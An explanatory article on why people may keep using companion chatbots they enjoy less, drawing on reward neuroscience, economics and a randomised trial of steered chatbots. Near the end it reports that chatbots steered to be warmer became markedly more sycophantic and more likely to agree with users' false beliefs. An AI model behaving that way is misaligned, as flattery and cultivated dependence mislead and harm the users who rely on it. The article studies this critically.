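# Wanting versus liking in compulsive use of companion and social chatbots

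## What wanting, liking and compulsive chatbot use mean

Psychologists who study reward distinguish between *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it. People mostly want what they enjoy, but they can also keep wanting and returning to an experience that gives them less and less pleasure. Neuroscientists worked out the distinction in laboratory animals and built a theory of drug addiction on it. Researchers have since applied it to gambling, food and, most recently, chatbots that people use for company.

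Anna, an invented user, installed a companion app two months ago. In the first weeks the conversations delighted her, and she would have rated most of them around 80 out of 100. It is now 12:40 a.m., and she meant to be asleep by midnight. Tonight's replies are much like ones she has read before, and she would rate the chat perhaps 50. Her phone lights up with a message from the app, and she opens it again.

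In the company's usage statistics, Anna looks like a satisfied customer.

### The pull and the considered wish

In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Robinson distinguish "wanting", in quotation marks, from wanting without them. The first is a pull triggered by cues, and the second is a desire with a goal the person could state. The pull comes in pulses, which can be triggered by something the person has learned to associate with the reward or by a vivid mental picture of it. Stress and excitement make the pull stronger. It depends mainly on dopamine systems in the brain, while pleasure depends on smaller, separate circuits. The pull can also go against the person's plans. Berridge and Robinson give the example of a recovering addict who sincerely wishes to abstain but relapses after encountering a drug cue.

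Anna has a considered wish to sleep, a pull towards her phone that the lit screen triggered, and a pleasure of 50 out of 100. *Compulsive use*, meaning repeated use that a person finds hard to limit despite wishing to or despite harm, is mainly a conflict between the pull and the considered wish. *Decoupling* is a divergence over time between the pull and the pleasure. Anna has both problems, but either can occur without the other. Someone who loves every minute of a role-play app and still can't put it down at midnight is using it compulsively without decoupling. Someone whose enjoyment has fallen while their interest has risen slightly shows decoupling, but may be able to delete the app easily.

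Chatbot researchers use a looser definition of wanting. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, define liking as how engaging or pleasurable an experience is and wanting as a desire to seek or continue it. That is a sensible working definition, but it includes stated desires as well as cue-triggered ones. If a person reports on a questionnaire that they would like more conversations, it's hard to tell from the answer alone whether they feel the kind of pull Berridge and Robinson describe or have calmly judged that the conversations are worthwhile.

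### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists have a version of the same distinction that is more useful for thinking about products. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) pointed out in *Back to Bentham?* that "utility" has had two meanings. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which an observer infers from what people do. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, the meaning Jeremy Bentham used in the eighteenth century. Modern economists kept the first meaning and largely dropped the second, arguing that nobody can measure feelings and that rational people will choose whatever feels best anyway.

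In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster without preference. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

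Two further terms describe judgments that come between feeling and choosing. *Remembered utility* is a person's verdict on an episode afterwards, and *predicted utility* is their belief about how a future episode will feel. Neither is very accurate. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, plus another 30 while it warmed to 15°C. The longer trial involved more pain in total, but 69% chose it when asked which to repeat. They had apparently judged each trial by the average of its worst and last moments and more or less ignored how long the pain lasted. In another study, people could not predict how their own taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption.

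What should the total have been? Kahneman and colleagues derive an answer from a few axioms, for instance that adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total value alone and that making any moment better cannot make the whole worse. Write u(t) for how good the experience feels at time t, with zero for neutral. The total is then

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a scaling function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. In words: add up the feeling over every moment. Duration counts fully, which is just what memory gets wrong. On this account an hour of mildly dreary chat with a lovely goodbye at the end could leave Anna with a good memory of a poor hour.

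The pull on Anna differs from the cold-water mistake. The cold-water volunteers chose badly because they misremembered the experience, and an accurate memory would presumably have fixed the choice. Anna may already know that tonight's chat will be dull. Berridge and Robinson hold that, in addiction, the pull can persist for years in people who don't expect the drug to be very pleasant. If something similar happens with chatbots, reminding users how little they enjoyed the last session would not help much.

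### From heavy use to benefit

Companies measure *engagement* by counting the messages a user sends, the minutes they spend and the days on which they return. Treating heavy use as evidence that a product benefits its users assumes that people choose what is good for them.

Kahneman and colleagues expect the assumption behind this inference to be a good approximation in many situations and a severe failure in others. They deny only that a choice, by itself, proves a good experience. They say they are not arguing for paternalism, because the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it are reasons to leave people's choices alone even when they choose badly.

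People can reasonably want things other than pleasure from a chatbot. For example, someone might be right to rehearse a difficult conversation with their mother even if they find it unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility a relevant standard. Company, comfort and entertainment seem to be such cases, but help with a tax return is not.

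If wanting and liking can each rise or fall over time, there are four possible paths. Kirk and colleagues give each a name.

| Wanting | Liking | Name | A user on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | aligned engagement | enjoys the chats more and looks forward to them more |
| falls | falls | aligned disengagement | gets bored and drifts away |
| falls | rises | decoupled satiation | enjoys the chats when they happen and feels little need for them |
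| rises | falls | decoupled dependency | enjoys the chats less and finds them harder to do without |

Anna's path, decoupled dependency, is the one that would signal a problem, but the word "dependency" is a bit strong for what the classification requires. It uses only the *direction* of each change, so a person whose liking falls from 90 to 88 while their wanting rises from 10 to 12 is classified the same way as a person whose life is falling apart. The pattern can also be harmless. As Kirk and colleagues note, the excitement of a human relationship also wears off while attachment deepens, and nobody considers a long marriage a disorder for that reason. But a marriage continues to provide benefits such as support and mutual understanding. The pattern is therefore a warning, and whether it matters depends on what else the person is getting or losing.

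Usage data alone cannot separate these paths. Suppose a second user, Ben, opens the same app on the same nights as Anna and sends the same number of messages, but his enjoyment ratings have risen from 50 to 80 while hers have fallen from 80 to 50. The company's log is identical for both because it records what they did, not how much they enjoyed it. Even a year of these logs for a million users would not show the difference between Anna and Ben.

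Use can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with wanting or liking. Ben might lose his job and have more free evenings. Anna might open the app out of habit, before she feels any urge to. A price rise could drive away people who were enjoying the app. To tell the paths apart, researchers have to measure liking separately and more than once, because Anna and Ben could both give a rating of 65 while her liking is falling and his is rising.

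### How many people use chatbots for company

Some chatbots are designed for companionship. Replika and Character.AI offer characters that users can befriend, romance or role-play with, and Snapchat has put a chatbot called My AI inside its messaging app. People also confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A chatbot can therefore be a *companion chatbot* because of how it is used as much as how it was designed, as when someone turns to ChatGPT late at night to talk about a break-up.

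Most emotional use appears to happen on general-purpose products. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults in 2025, before a trial began, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Among these users, 68% chose general-purpose AI and 5% chose AI designed for companionship. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but participants came from an online research panel and had signed up for a chatbot study, so 33% may be too high for the country as a whole.

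Newer figures from the United States look much lower overall, but they vary widely by age. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, of whom 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), also from Pew, reports shares of 20% and 7% among adults under 30, and 2% and 1% among those 65 and over.

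Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much higher figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users" in a May 2026 survey. This group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within the group, 66% had used a chatbot for entertainment, 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up a little over 5% of all adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. The surveys probably differ more in how they define a companion than in the behaviour they measured. General-purpose products also dominate in the Elon group, where 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

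Emotional use seems to be growing in Britain as well. Enock and Margetts's survey report *Large Language Models in the UK* (Oxford Internet Institute, July 2026) found that AI users there increasingly turn to AI for personal support, emotional advice and companionship.

These figures show how many people use chatbots in these ways. Far fewer are heavy users, and compulsive users would be fewer still. None of these percentages measures compulsive use.

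### Behavioural addiction and diagnosis

People often call heavy chatbot use "addiction". The psychologist Mark Griffiths has proposed six components that a behaviour should show before the word applies, and researchers have used them to build questionnaires about gaming, social media and smartphones. In Anna's case they would look like this:

- Salience: the app dominates her thoughts even when she isn't using it. (This is a different idea from *incentive salience*, the technical name for the property that makes a reward or its cue attractive.)
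- Mood modification: she uses it to calm down or to lift her spirits.
- Tolerance: she needs longer sessions to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: she feels irritable or low when she can't reach it.
- Conflict: it causes trouble with other people, with her work or sleep, or with her own intentions.
- Relapse: she deletes it, and reinstalls it a week later.

None of the six components directly measures whether she still enjoys the conversations. Tolerance comes closest, since it implies that she gets less out of each minute. Someone in the first month of a love affair would also show strong salience and mood modification, so conflict and relapse are probably the best signs of compulsion. A high score on such a questionnaire is evidence of compulsive use, but it is weaker evidence that wanting has decoupled from liking, because a person can have all six symptoms and still enjoy the conversations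 very much.

Neither the World Health Organization's classification of diseases nor the American Psychiatric Association's manual has an entry for chatbot addiction. Both include gambling disorder. The WHO also includes gaming disorder, while the APA lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Kirk and colleagues call for research on how the clinical markers of dependence carry over to AI. They also distinguish severe dependency, in which people pursue something despite damage to their health or livelihood, from a milder and more common pattern in which an activity crowds out sleep, exercise and time with friends. Anna, who will be tired at work tomorrow, so far fits the milder pattern.

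## How wanting can grow without liking: theory and laboratory evidence

Anna feels a growing pull towards conversations that she enjoys less and less. This would be hard to explain if one brain system produced both the pull and the pleasure, which is what most neuroscientists believed in the 1980s. They thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and that animals and people sought these things for that pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount that they shared this view until a series of experiments on rats changed their minds.

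### Dopamine and the taste of sugar

Researchers use a rat's facial reactions as a rough measure of how much it likes a taste, since it can't give a rating. Rats, monkeys and human babies all lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter. In a *taste reactivity* test, experimenters squirt a solution into a rat's mouth and count these reactions. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution, so the test can measure liking even in an animal that has no motivation to seek food or drink.

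Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change how much rats licked their lips, although rats with less dopamine should lick less if dopamine produces pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues then injected a neurotoxin that destroyed nearly all of the relevant dopamine connections. Some rats lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two deep brain regions important for motivation and movement. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when sugar water reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats do.

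Two further results make it unlikely that the licking was a leftover reflex that no longer reflected how good the sugar was. After training that gave the rats an aversion to a sweet taste, they gaped at it instead of licking their lips. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also made them lick their lips more at a different sweet taste. Their reactions could therefore still become more negative or more positive. Nobody can check what a rat feels, though, and Robinson and Berridge put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the visible reaction rather than the feeling.

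Raising dopamine increased motivation but, again, did not affect pleasure. Rats with stimulated dopamine systems pursued and ate more food, but they did not lick their lips more than before.

Pleasure depends on different brain chemistry from wanting. The nucleus accumbens and the nearby ventral pallidum contain small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, where injections of opioids (relatives of morphine) make the rat lick its lips more when it tastes sugar. Endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, have a similar effect in the accumbens. Opioid injections elsewhere in the accumbens can make a rat eat more without increasing its lip-licking. According to Berridge and Robinson, the circuits for liking are also more fragile than those for wanting, which may partly explain why strong desires are more common than strong pleasures.

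*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) lists learning as a third component of reward, alongside wanting and liking. Anna has learned that a lit screen often means a message from the app. She could know this without feeling an urge to look, just as someone full from lunch can walk past a bakery without wanting to go in.

### From repeated exposure to a stronger pull

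Robinson and Berridge proposed *incentive-sensitisation theory* in 1993 by combining the dopamine results with a discovery from drug research. Some effects of a drug grow with repeated doses, instead of weakening as they do in tolerance. Pharmacologists call this growth *sensitisation*. For example, when a rat receives the same dose of amphetamine several times, with gaps in between, it becomes more active and its brain releases more dopamine than after the first dose.

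According to the theory, repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine systems of susceptible people. Since those systems produce wanting and not liking, people want the drug more while their pleasure from it stays level or falls. They also learn to associate certain sights, sounds and places with the drug, and these cues then trigger the heightened wanting. Sensitisation can last for months or years after the last dose, so the wanting can continue long after withdrawal ends.

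The pattern of use matters as well as the amount. Rats that take cocaine in short binges separated by pauses become more strongly motivated to get it than rats with continuous access for six or more hours a day. Individuals also differ greatly. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and they think many people who take drugs heavily in their twenties and then stop may never have become strongly sensitised.

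A sensitised system overreacts to particular cues in places where the reward seems available, but it isn't constantly overactive. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they can't smoke, but start to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination. If something similar happened with a companion app, Anna might hardly think about the app during a shift without her phone, then feel a strong urge to use it on the bus home. An average of her cravings over the whole day would hide this pattern.

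The theory originally covered only drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now believe that some vulnerable people can become sensitised through gambling, food or sex alone. They cite brain scans in which compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour react unusually strongly to the relevant cues. These scans compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so the stronger reaction could be a cause of the problem, a result of it, or a trait that was there all along. Extending the theory from gambling to chatbot conversations requires a further inference.

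### Dissociations in people

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, which makes it a rough human counterpart to the rat experiments. Patients can be apathetic about food and other rewards, but they give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

Their treatment provides evidence in the other direction. Some Parkinson's medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or internet use. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have such problems. A smaller group of patients crave and take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, a drug that the brain converts to dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to get it. They don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients. In one brain-imaging study,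 the amount of dopamine L-dopa released in these patients correlated with how strongly they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. This is probably the best human evidence for the theory, because a change in dopamine came before the change in behaviour, though these drugs act on the brain far more directly than any conversation could.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for an intravenous dose and a second for salt water. On one day, the cocaine dose was too weak to produce any feeling or detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying the two equally, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often. Opioid users behaved similarly with a very low dose of morphine. So people can pursue a reward without enjoying it or even noticing that they want it. A questionnaire about craving would have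 missed this preference, and asking chatbot users how much they want the next conversation could miss a similar one.

Robinson and Berridge say their theory never required liking to fall. They were replying to critics who argued that the theory fails because addicted people often go on enjoying their drug. They accept some of the blame for the confusion, since a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in moderate decline. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking "remained high and stable".

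These drinkers would not fit any of the four paths that Kirk and colleagues use to classify chatbot users, because each path requires liking to rise or fall. Incentive-sensitisation theory predicts their pattern of rising wanting and steady liking. Researchers who look only for falling liking could therefore miss users whose wanting has grown while their liking has stayed the same.

People sometimes take a drug that feels bad. Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro (2019), in *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, review studies of rats and of people in Rome who had used both heroin and cocaine for about 15 years on average. In certain settings, almost two thirds of these people remembered cocaine as mainly unpleasant, although they had taken it willingly. But wanting and liking also changed together with the setting. Both rats and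 people preferred heroin at home and cocaine away from home, and both seemed to enjoy each drug more in the place where they preferred to take it. Enjoyment seems to have some influence on what people choose, even after a long addiction.

The most extreme separation of wanting from liking was seen in rats. Experimenters used light to stimulate cells in a rat's amygdala, a region that can activate the dopamine systems, whenever the rat came near a rod that gave mild but painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. Wanting can therefore exist without any liking, at least when experimenters stimulate the brain directly.

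### Disputes about the theory

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that liking and wanting are normally two aspects of one reward system, except when a behaviour has become overlearned. For example, if fruit juice is worth 1, a 50% chance of getting it is worth 0.5 beforehand, and the juice is worth 1 once it arrives. Motivation and pleasure have different values here only because they occur at different times. Timing alone can therefore produce a gap between two ratings, and researchers who ask about wanting before a chat and liking after it should watch for this. The argument doesn't explain as easily why some rats enjoy sugar but won't cross a cage to get it.

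Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine goes up or down in addiction. Nora Volkow, George Koob and others have argued that long drug use weakens the dopamine system, partly because scans often find fewer dopamine receptors in addicted people. Robinson and Berridge respond that the loss of receptors may be a consequence of heavy use, and that the same people often show heightened reactions to drug cues. Context could explain part of the conflict, since people don't expect to take cocaine in a brain scanner. Badiani and colleagues also argue that dopamine may not be necessary for the rewarding effects of opioids and alcohol. Robinson and Berridge disagree about opioids, but they concede that many other brain chemicals are involved and that the exact circuitry is unsettled.

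Others object to calling addiction compulsive, because addicted people can respond to incentives and often resist temptation. Robinson and Berridge agree that nobody takes drugs involuntarily, as if blown along by the wind. They describe a *motivational compulsion*, which a person may resist many times but probably not every time. Suppose Anna ignores each late-night notification with probability 0.95 and receives 20 in a month. If the occasions are independent, her chance of ignoring all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she would give in at least once in most months.

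### A formula for the pull of a cue

The pull of a cue can change before an animal experiences the reward again, so it isn't just a record of how good the reward was in the past. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that showed this in rats. The rats learned that one tone came before sugar water and another before a solution three times as salty as the sea, which they disliked. Cells in the ventral pallidum fired strongly at the sugar tone but not at the salt tone. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that left them short of sodium, a condition they had never been in before. The next time the rats heard the salt tone, before they had tasted any more salt, the cells fired at least as strongly as they did at the sugar tone.

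Zhang and colleagues explain this by letting the animal's current state change the learned value of a reward on the spot. In the usual case, where a reward becomes more or less attractive without switching between good and bad, the formula is

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

- s is the present situation, including the cue.
- Ṽ(s) is the pull that the individual feels in that situation.
- r is the learned value of the reward immediately at hand.
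- κ (kappa) is a positive number for the state of the body and brain, such as hunger or sensitisation.
- s′ is the situation that comes next, and V(s′) is the learned value of everything expected from there on.
- γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

When κ is 1, the pull equals the learned value. Having just eaten lowers κ for food below 1, while appetite, amphetamine and sensitisation raise κ above 1. Since κ multiplies r but not V(s′), it scales only the immediately available reward.

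Zhang and colleagues tested this with rats that heard one cue, then a second, then received sugar. No reward is present at the first cue, so r is zero and multiplying it by κ has no effect. At the second cue, sugar comes next, so a rise in κ should increase that cue's pull. In ordinary rats, ventral pallidum cells responded most to the first cue, which gave the earliest warning of sugar. After sensitising doses of amphetamine, an injection of amphetamine before the test, or both, the response shifted towards the second cue. The response to the sugar itself did not change. The shift appeared the first time the rats heard the cues in their new state, before they could learn anything new about the sugar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence depends on the rats having wanted the second cue most, and that the salt experiment raised liking as well as wanting.

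Suppose Anna has a free half-hour. A chat with the app would give her 4 units of pleasure, and a call to a friend would give her 6. Neither has any later effects, so V(s′) is zero. If κ is 1 for both, the pulls are 4 and 6, and she calls her friend. If κ for the chat rises to 2, its pull becomes 2 × 4 = 8, and she chats. She still gets only 4 units of pleasure, 2 fewer than the call would have given her.

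She chooses the chat once its κ passes 1.5. A general increase in desire wouldn't change her choice. If a lonely evening doubled κ for both options, their pulls would be 8 and 12, and she would still call her friend. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each kind of reward its own κ. This is how they explain why people with drug addictions mostly want drugs and binge eaters mostly want food.

In this model, even a sincere plan can fail. At lunchtime both options are a step away, so κ applies to neither. With γ at 0.9, the chat has a value of 3.6 and the call 5.4, and Anna plans to call. In the evening the phone lights up, the chat is immediately available, and its pull jumps to 8. In rats, such surges end almost as soon as the cue disappears, even though the drug or the sensitisation remains. Turning off notifications might therefore help Anna even if it left her underlying sensitivity unchanged.

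In *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, Berridge and Aldridge (2008) describe these urges in Kahneman's terms, saying that a cue raises the decision utility of a reward at the moment of choice. In the example, the chat has a decision utility of 8 and an experienced utility of 4. The two vocabularies don't match exactly because, as Badiani and colleagues note, decision utility also includes deliberate reasoning. If Anna chats because she has promised herself to practise her Spanish, her promise raises the chat's decision utility without any cue.

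A wrong belief can produce the same choice. The example assumes that r, the learned value of the chat, matches what Anna will get tonight. If her expectations still came from the delightful first weeks, r might be 8, and she would choose the chat even with κ at 1. Someone who watched only her choices couldn't tell whether a high r or a high κ caused them, and could explain almost any choice afterwards by picking a convenient κ. The rat experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters changed κ deliberately and predicted the results.

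Zhang and colleagues present the model as a first step. Multiplying a negative number by a positive κ can't make it positive, so the formula can't explain how disgusting salt becomes attractive. For such cases they add the logarithm of κ to r instead. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplication is enough if a reward has several attributes, each with its own κ. Very salty water might have a value of 1 for supplying salt and −1 for upsetting the body's water balance. If κ is 1 for salt and 2 for water balance, the total is 1 − 2 = −1 and the rat avoids the water. If a salt shortage raises the κ for salt to 3, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the rat drinks. A late-night chat could likewise offer comfort and cause embarrassment, and a bad day could make the user want the comfort more without making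 the chat any less embarrassing.

### Rational addiction and cue-triggered mistakes

Economic models of addiction differ on whether people like Anna are making a mistake. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treat the addict as someone who plans ahead. A person's satisfaction at any moment, u(c, S), depends on current use, c, and a stock of past use, S. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock lowers overall satisfaction but makes each further dose more valuable. The person foresees both effects and chooses the pattern of use that gives the most satisfaction over a lifetime.

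Under this model, use can rise while enjoyment falls. Suppose that in the first week Anna values an evening with the app at 6 and an evening without it at 5. After two months, the values are 4 and 1. Her enjoyment has fallen by a third, but the advantage of chatting has grown from 1 to 3, so she has good reason to chat more. To rule this out, researchers would have to find out what her evenings are like without the app, as well as how much she enjoys it.

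Becker and Murphy's model explains broken plans less well. In its basic form, people carry out their plans unless their circumstances or information change. They would not keep resolving to sleep at midnight and then keep opening the app, or pay for software to lock it.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), drew on the neuroscience to explain such behaviour. In their model, a person usually makes decisions in a "cold" mode, weighing costs and benefits sensibly. Cues can trigger a "hot" mode, in which the person uses the drug regardless of what they would otherwise prefer. Past use and time spent around cues make this more likely. People know they have this weakness and can plan for it, for instance by staying away from a bar or, in Anna's case, by charging her phone in the kitchen.

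κ varies by degree, so with κ at 2 for the chat, a user would still choose a call worth 9 units. In Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, which is all-or-nothing, the user would not. Their model also differs from Becker and Murphy's in its policy implications. If heavy users are carrying out a plan that suits them, as Becker and Murphy assume, interfering with their use makes them worse off unless it protects someone else. If cues trigger mistakes, as in Bernheim and Rangel's model, removing cues or helping people restrict their own future access can benefit the users themselves.

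### Other explanations of heavy use with little pleasure

*Habit*, an automatic response to a familiar situation, could also explain why Anna uses the app heavily but gives it mediocre ratings, even without sensitisation. Robinson and Berridge retell a story about a smoker who was telling a visitor that eating an apple helped him avoid cigarettes when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Finishing food had triggered his smoking routine while his attention was elsewhere. Anna may open the app just as automatically whenever she gets into bed.

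Many researchers test for habit by *devaluation*, making a reward less pleasant and seeing whether people still work for it. Robinson and Berridge object that people may persist for other reasons, including that they strongly want the reward. The brain-imaging analysis *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* cites experiments in which cues led people to consume more sweets or cigarettes after they had had their fill, which either habit or wanting could explain. The effort people make may be a better way to tell the two apart. People with addictions often have to find money, locate a supplier and negotiate a purchase, which takes more ingenuity than following a fixed routine. Similarly, opening an app by reflex would look like habit, but creating a second account to get round a time limit would not.

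*Relief from distress* is another candidate. In an older theory of addiction, each pleasant drug effect triggers an opposing unpleasant process, which grows with repetition until people take the drug mainly to stop feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs for relief, but they doubt it is the main cause of addiction, because people also relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Relief deserves more weight for chatbots, since loneliness doesn't wear off in a few weeks as withdrawal does. A chat Anna rates at 50 may be a great improvement on an evening she would have rated at 20.

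*Present bias* is a tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight compared with everything later. It has a close mathematical relation to the κ model, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Written out in full, the pull is κr + γr′ + γ²r″ and so on, where r′ and r″ are the rewards at the next two steps. Dividing by κ gives

r + (1/κ)(γr′ + γ²r″ + …)

which is the standard formula for present bias, with every later reward reduced by a factor of 1/κ. When κ is 2, tomorrow counts for half as much as it otherwise would. But present bias applies to every immediate reward, while κ can be high for a single one. It could explain why Anna chats instead of sleeping, since the benefits of sleep arrive in the morning. It couldn't explain why she prefers a chat worth 4 to a call worth 6 that is just as immediate. If calling a friend involved an awkward first few minutes, present bias would become a plausible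 explanation again.

Users may also form an *attachment* to a chatbot. People seek out those they are attached to, especially when upset, and feel distress when separated from them. They don't need to enjoy every conversation; some people regularly phone a parent they find difficult. An attached user would want one particular character and might get little comfort from a replacement that wrote equally good replies.

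Finally, Anna may be making *reasonable use* of the app for comfort. She might rate a chat at 50 and decide on a calm morning that half an hour of company was worth it. Her missed bedtime counts against this explanation, but many heavy users may have no such conflict.

The table lists, for each explanation, what we would expect if it were the only one at work. These expectations are inferences from the mechanisms, not findings about chatbots.

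| Explanation | Liking | Effort | Response to cues | After devaluation | During enforced abstinence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive sensitisation | level or falling | high, including new ways round obstacles | strong, in short bursts | use falls less than enjoyment does | urges return when cues appear, even months later |
| Habit | any level | low; an obstacle breaks the routine | automatic in familiar settings | the routine continues | little distress; fingers still go to the app |
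| Relief from distress | low, but better than the mood beforehand | rises with distress | strongest when the person feels bad | use continues if the chat still soothes | bad feelings return; other relief helps |
| Present bias | modest but immediate | low; small delays put people off | any easy, quick reward tempts | use falls | the person may welcome it in advance; other quick rewards take over |
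| Attachment | may fade while the bond deepens | high for one character, low for a substitute | strongest to reminders of that character | use survives dull conversations | the person misses that character |
| Reasonable use for comfort | modest, and worthwhile on reflection | in proportion to the benefit | weak; use follows need | use falls as the benefit falls | inconvenience, then a substitute |

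Sensitisation, habit and attachment can all keep people using a chatbot after it becomes duller, so the devaluation tests that researchers have begun to run on social media need to be combined with measures of effort and response to cues. A sequence of events would be better evidence than any single measure. Suppose Anna deletes the app, feels fine for two months, and then goes to some trouble to reinstall it after seeing an advert, though she expects the chats to be dull and is in a good mood. This fits sensitisation well and fits relief, habit and reasonable use badly. If she had missed one character throughout the two months, attachment would be the better explanation.

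The explanations can also reinforce one another. Withdrawal, like stress, can both make people feel bad and strengthen the pull of drug cues. If Anna opens the app mostly on bad days, she may be seeking relief, or the bad day may have made the lit screen harder to ignore, or both.

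## A four-week trial that tracked wanting and liking for a chatbot

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), gave about 2,000 people a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned some people a warm chatbot that behaved as if it wanted a relationship with them, and others a cold, formal one. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and reported every week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups was probably caused by the chatbot's behaviour. This is about the most direct evidence on whether wanting and liking separate in people who use chatbots, though it's easy to read too much into it.

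### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues call the warm behaviour *relationship-seeking*. It includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user.

Written instructions are the obvious way to make a chatbot warmer or colder, but users can undo them. In simulated conversations, a request such as "act more like a tool" lowered the relationship-seeking scores of instructed chatbots by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. A drop that large would have erased most of the difference between the groups in a trial.

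The researchers used a *steering vector* instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

A′ = A + λv

- A is the model's ordinary activations at that layer.
- v is the steering vector.
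- λ (lambda) is the dose. A λ of 1 adds one copy of the vector, a λ of −1 subtracts one copy, and a λ of 0 leaves the model as it was.

To find v, the researchers had three language models write roughly 5,500 test cases. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one in a given situation, such as a user wanting emotional support. A training procedure then adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download but is far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

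The researchers made five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The steered versions barely changed their style when asked to, but the unsteered version (λ = 0) changed as easily as the instructed chatbots had. The main comparisons were therefore between the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) and the two cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while remaining almost as coherent as before.

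As the model became warmer, it also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a similar link in five other models, which became about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs after researchers retrained them to sound warmer. Participants in the four-week trial may therefore have been responding to flattery as much as to friendliness. This may not matter much for judging real companion products, since their users probably get both.

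### What the participants did

The main study had 2,026 participants. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, and 89% of them completed the month. Besides the version of the chatbot, chance determined two other things:

- the topic, which was either emotional and personal matters or debates about UK policy
- the chatbot's memory, meaning whether it could draw on the participant's earlier conversations.

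After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. They also reported their mood before and after each conversation. They answered questions about attachment once a week and completed questionnaires about mental health and loneliness at the start and end of the month.

In a second study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered the closing questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between one conversation and twenty are weaker evidence than comparisons within the main study.

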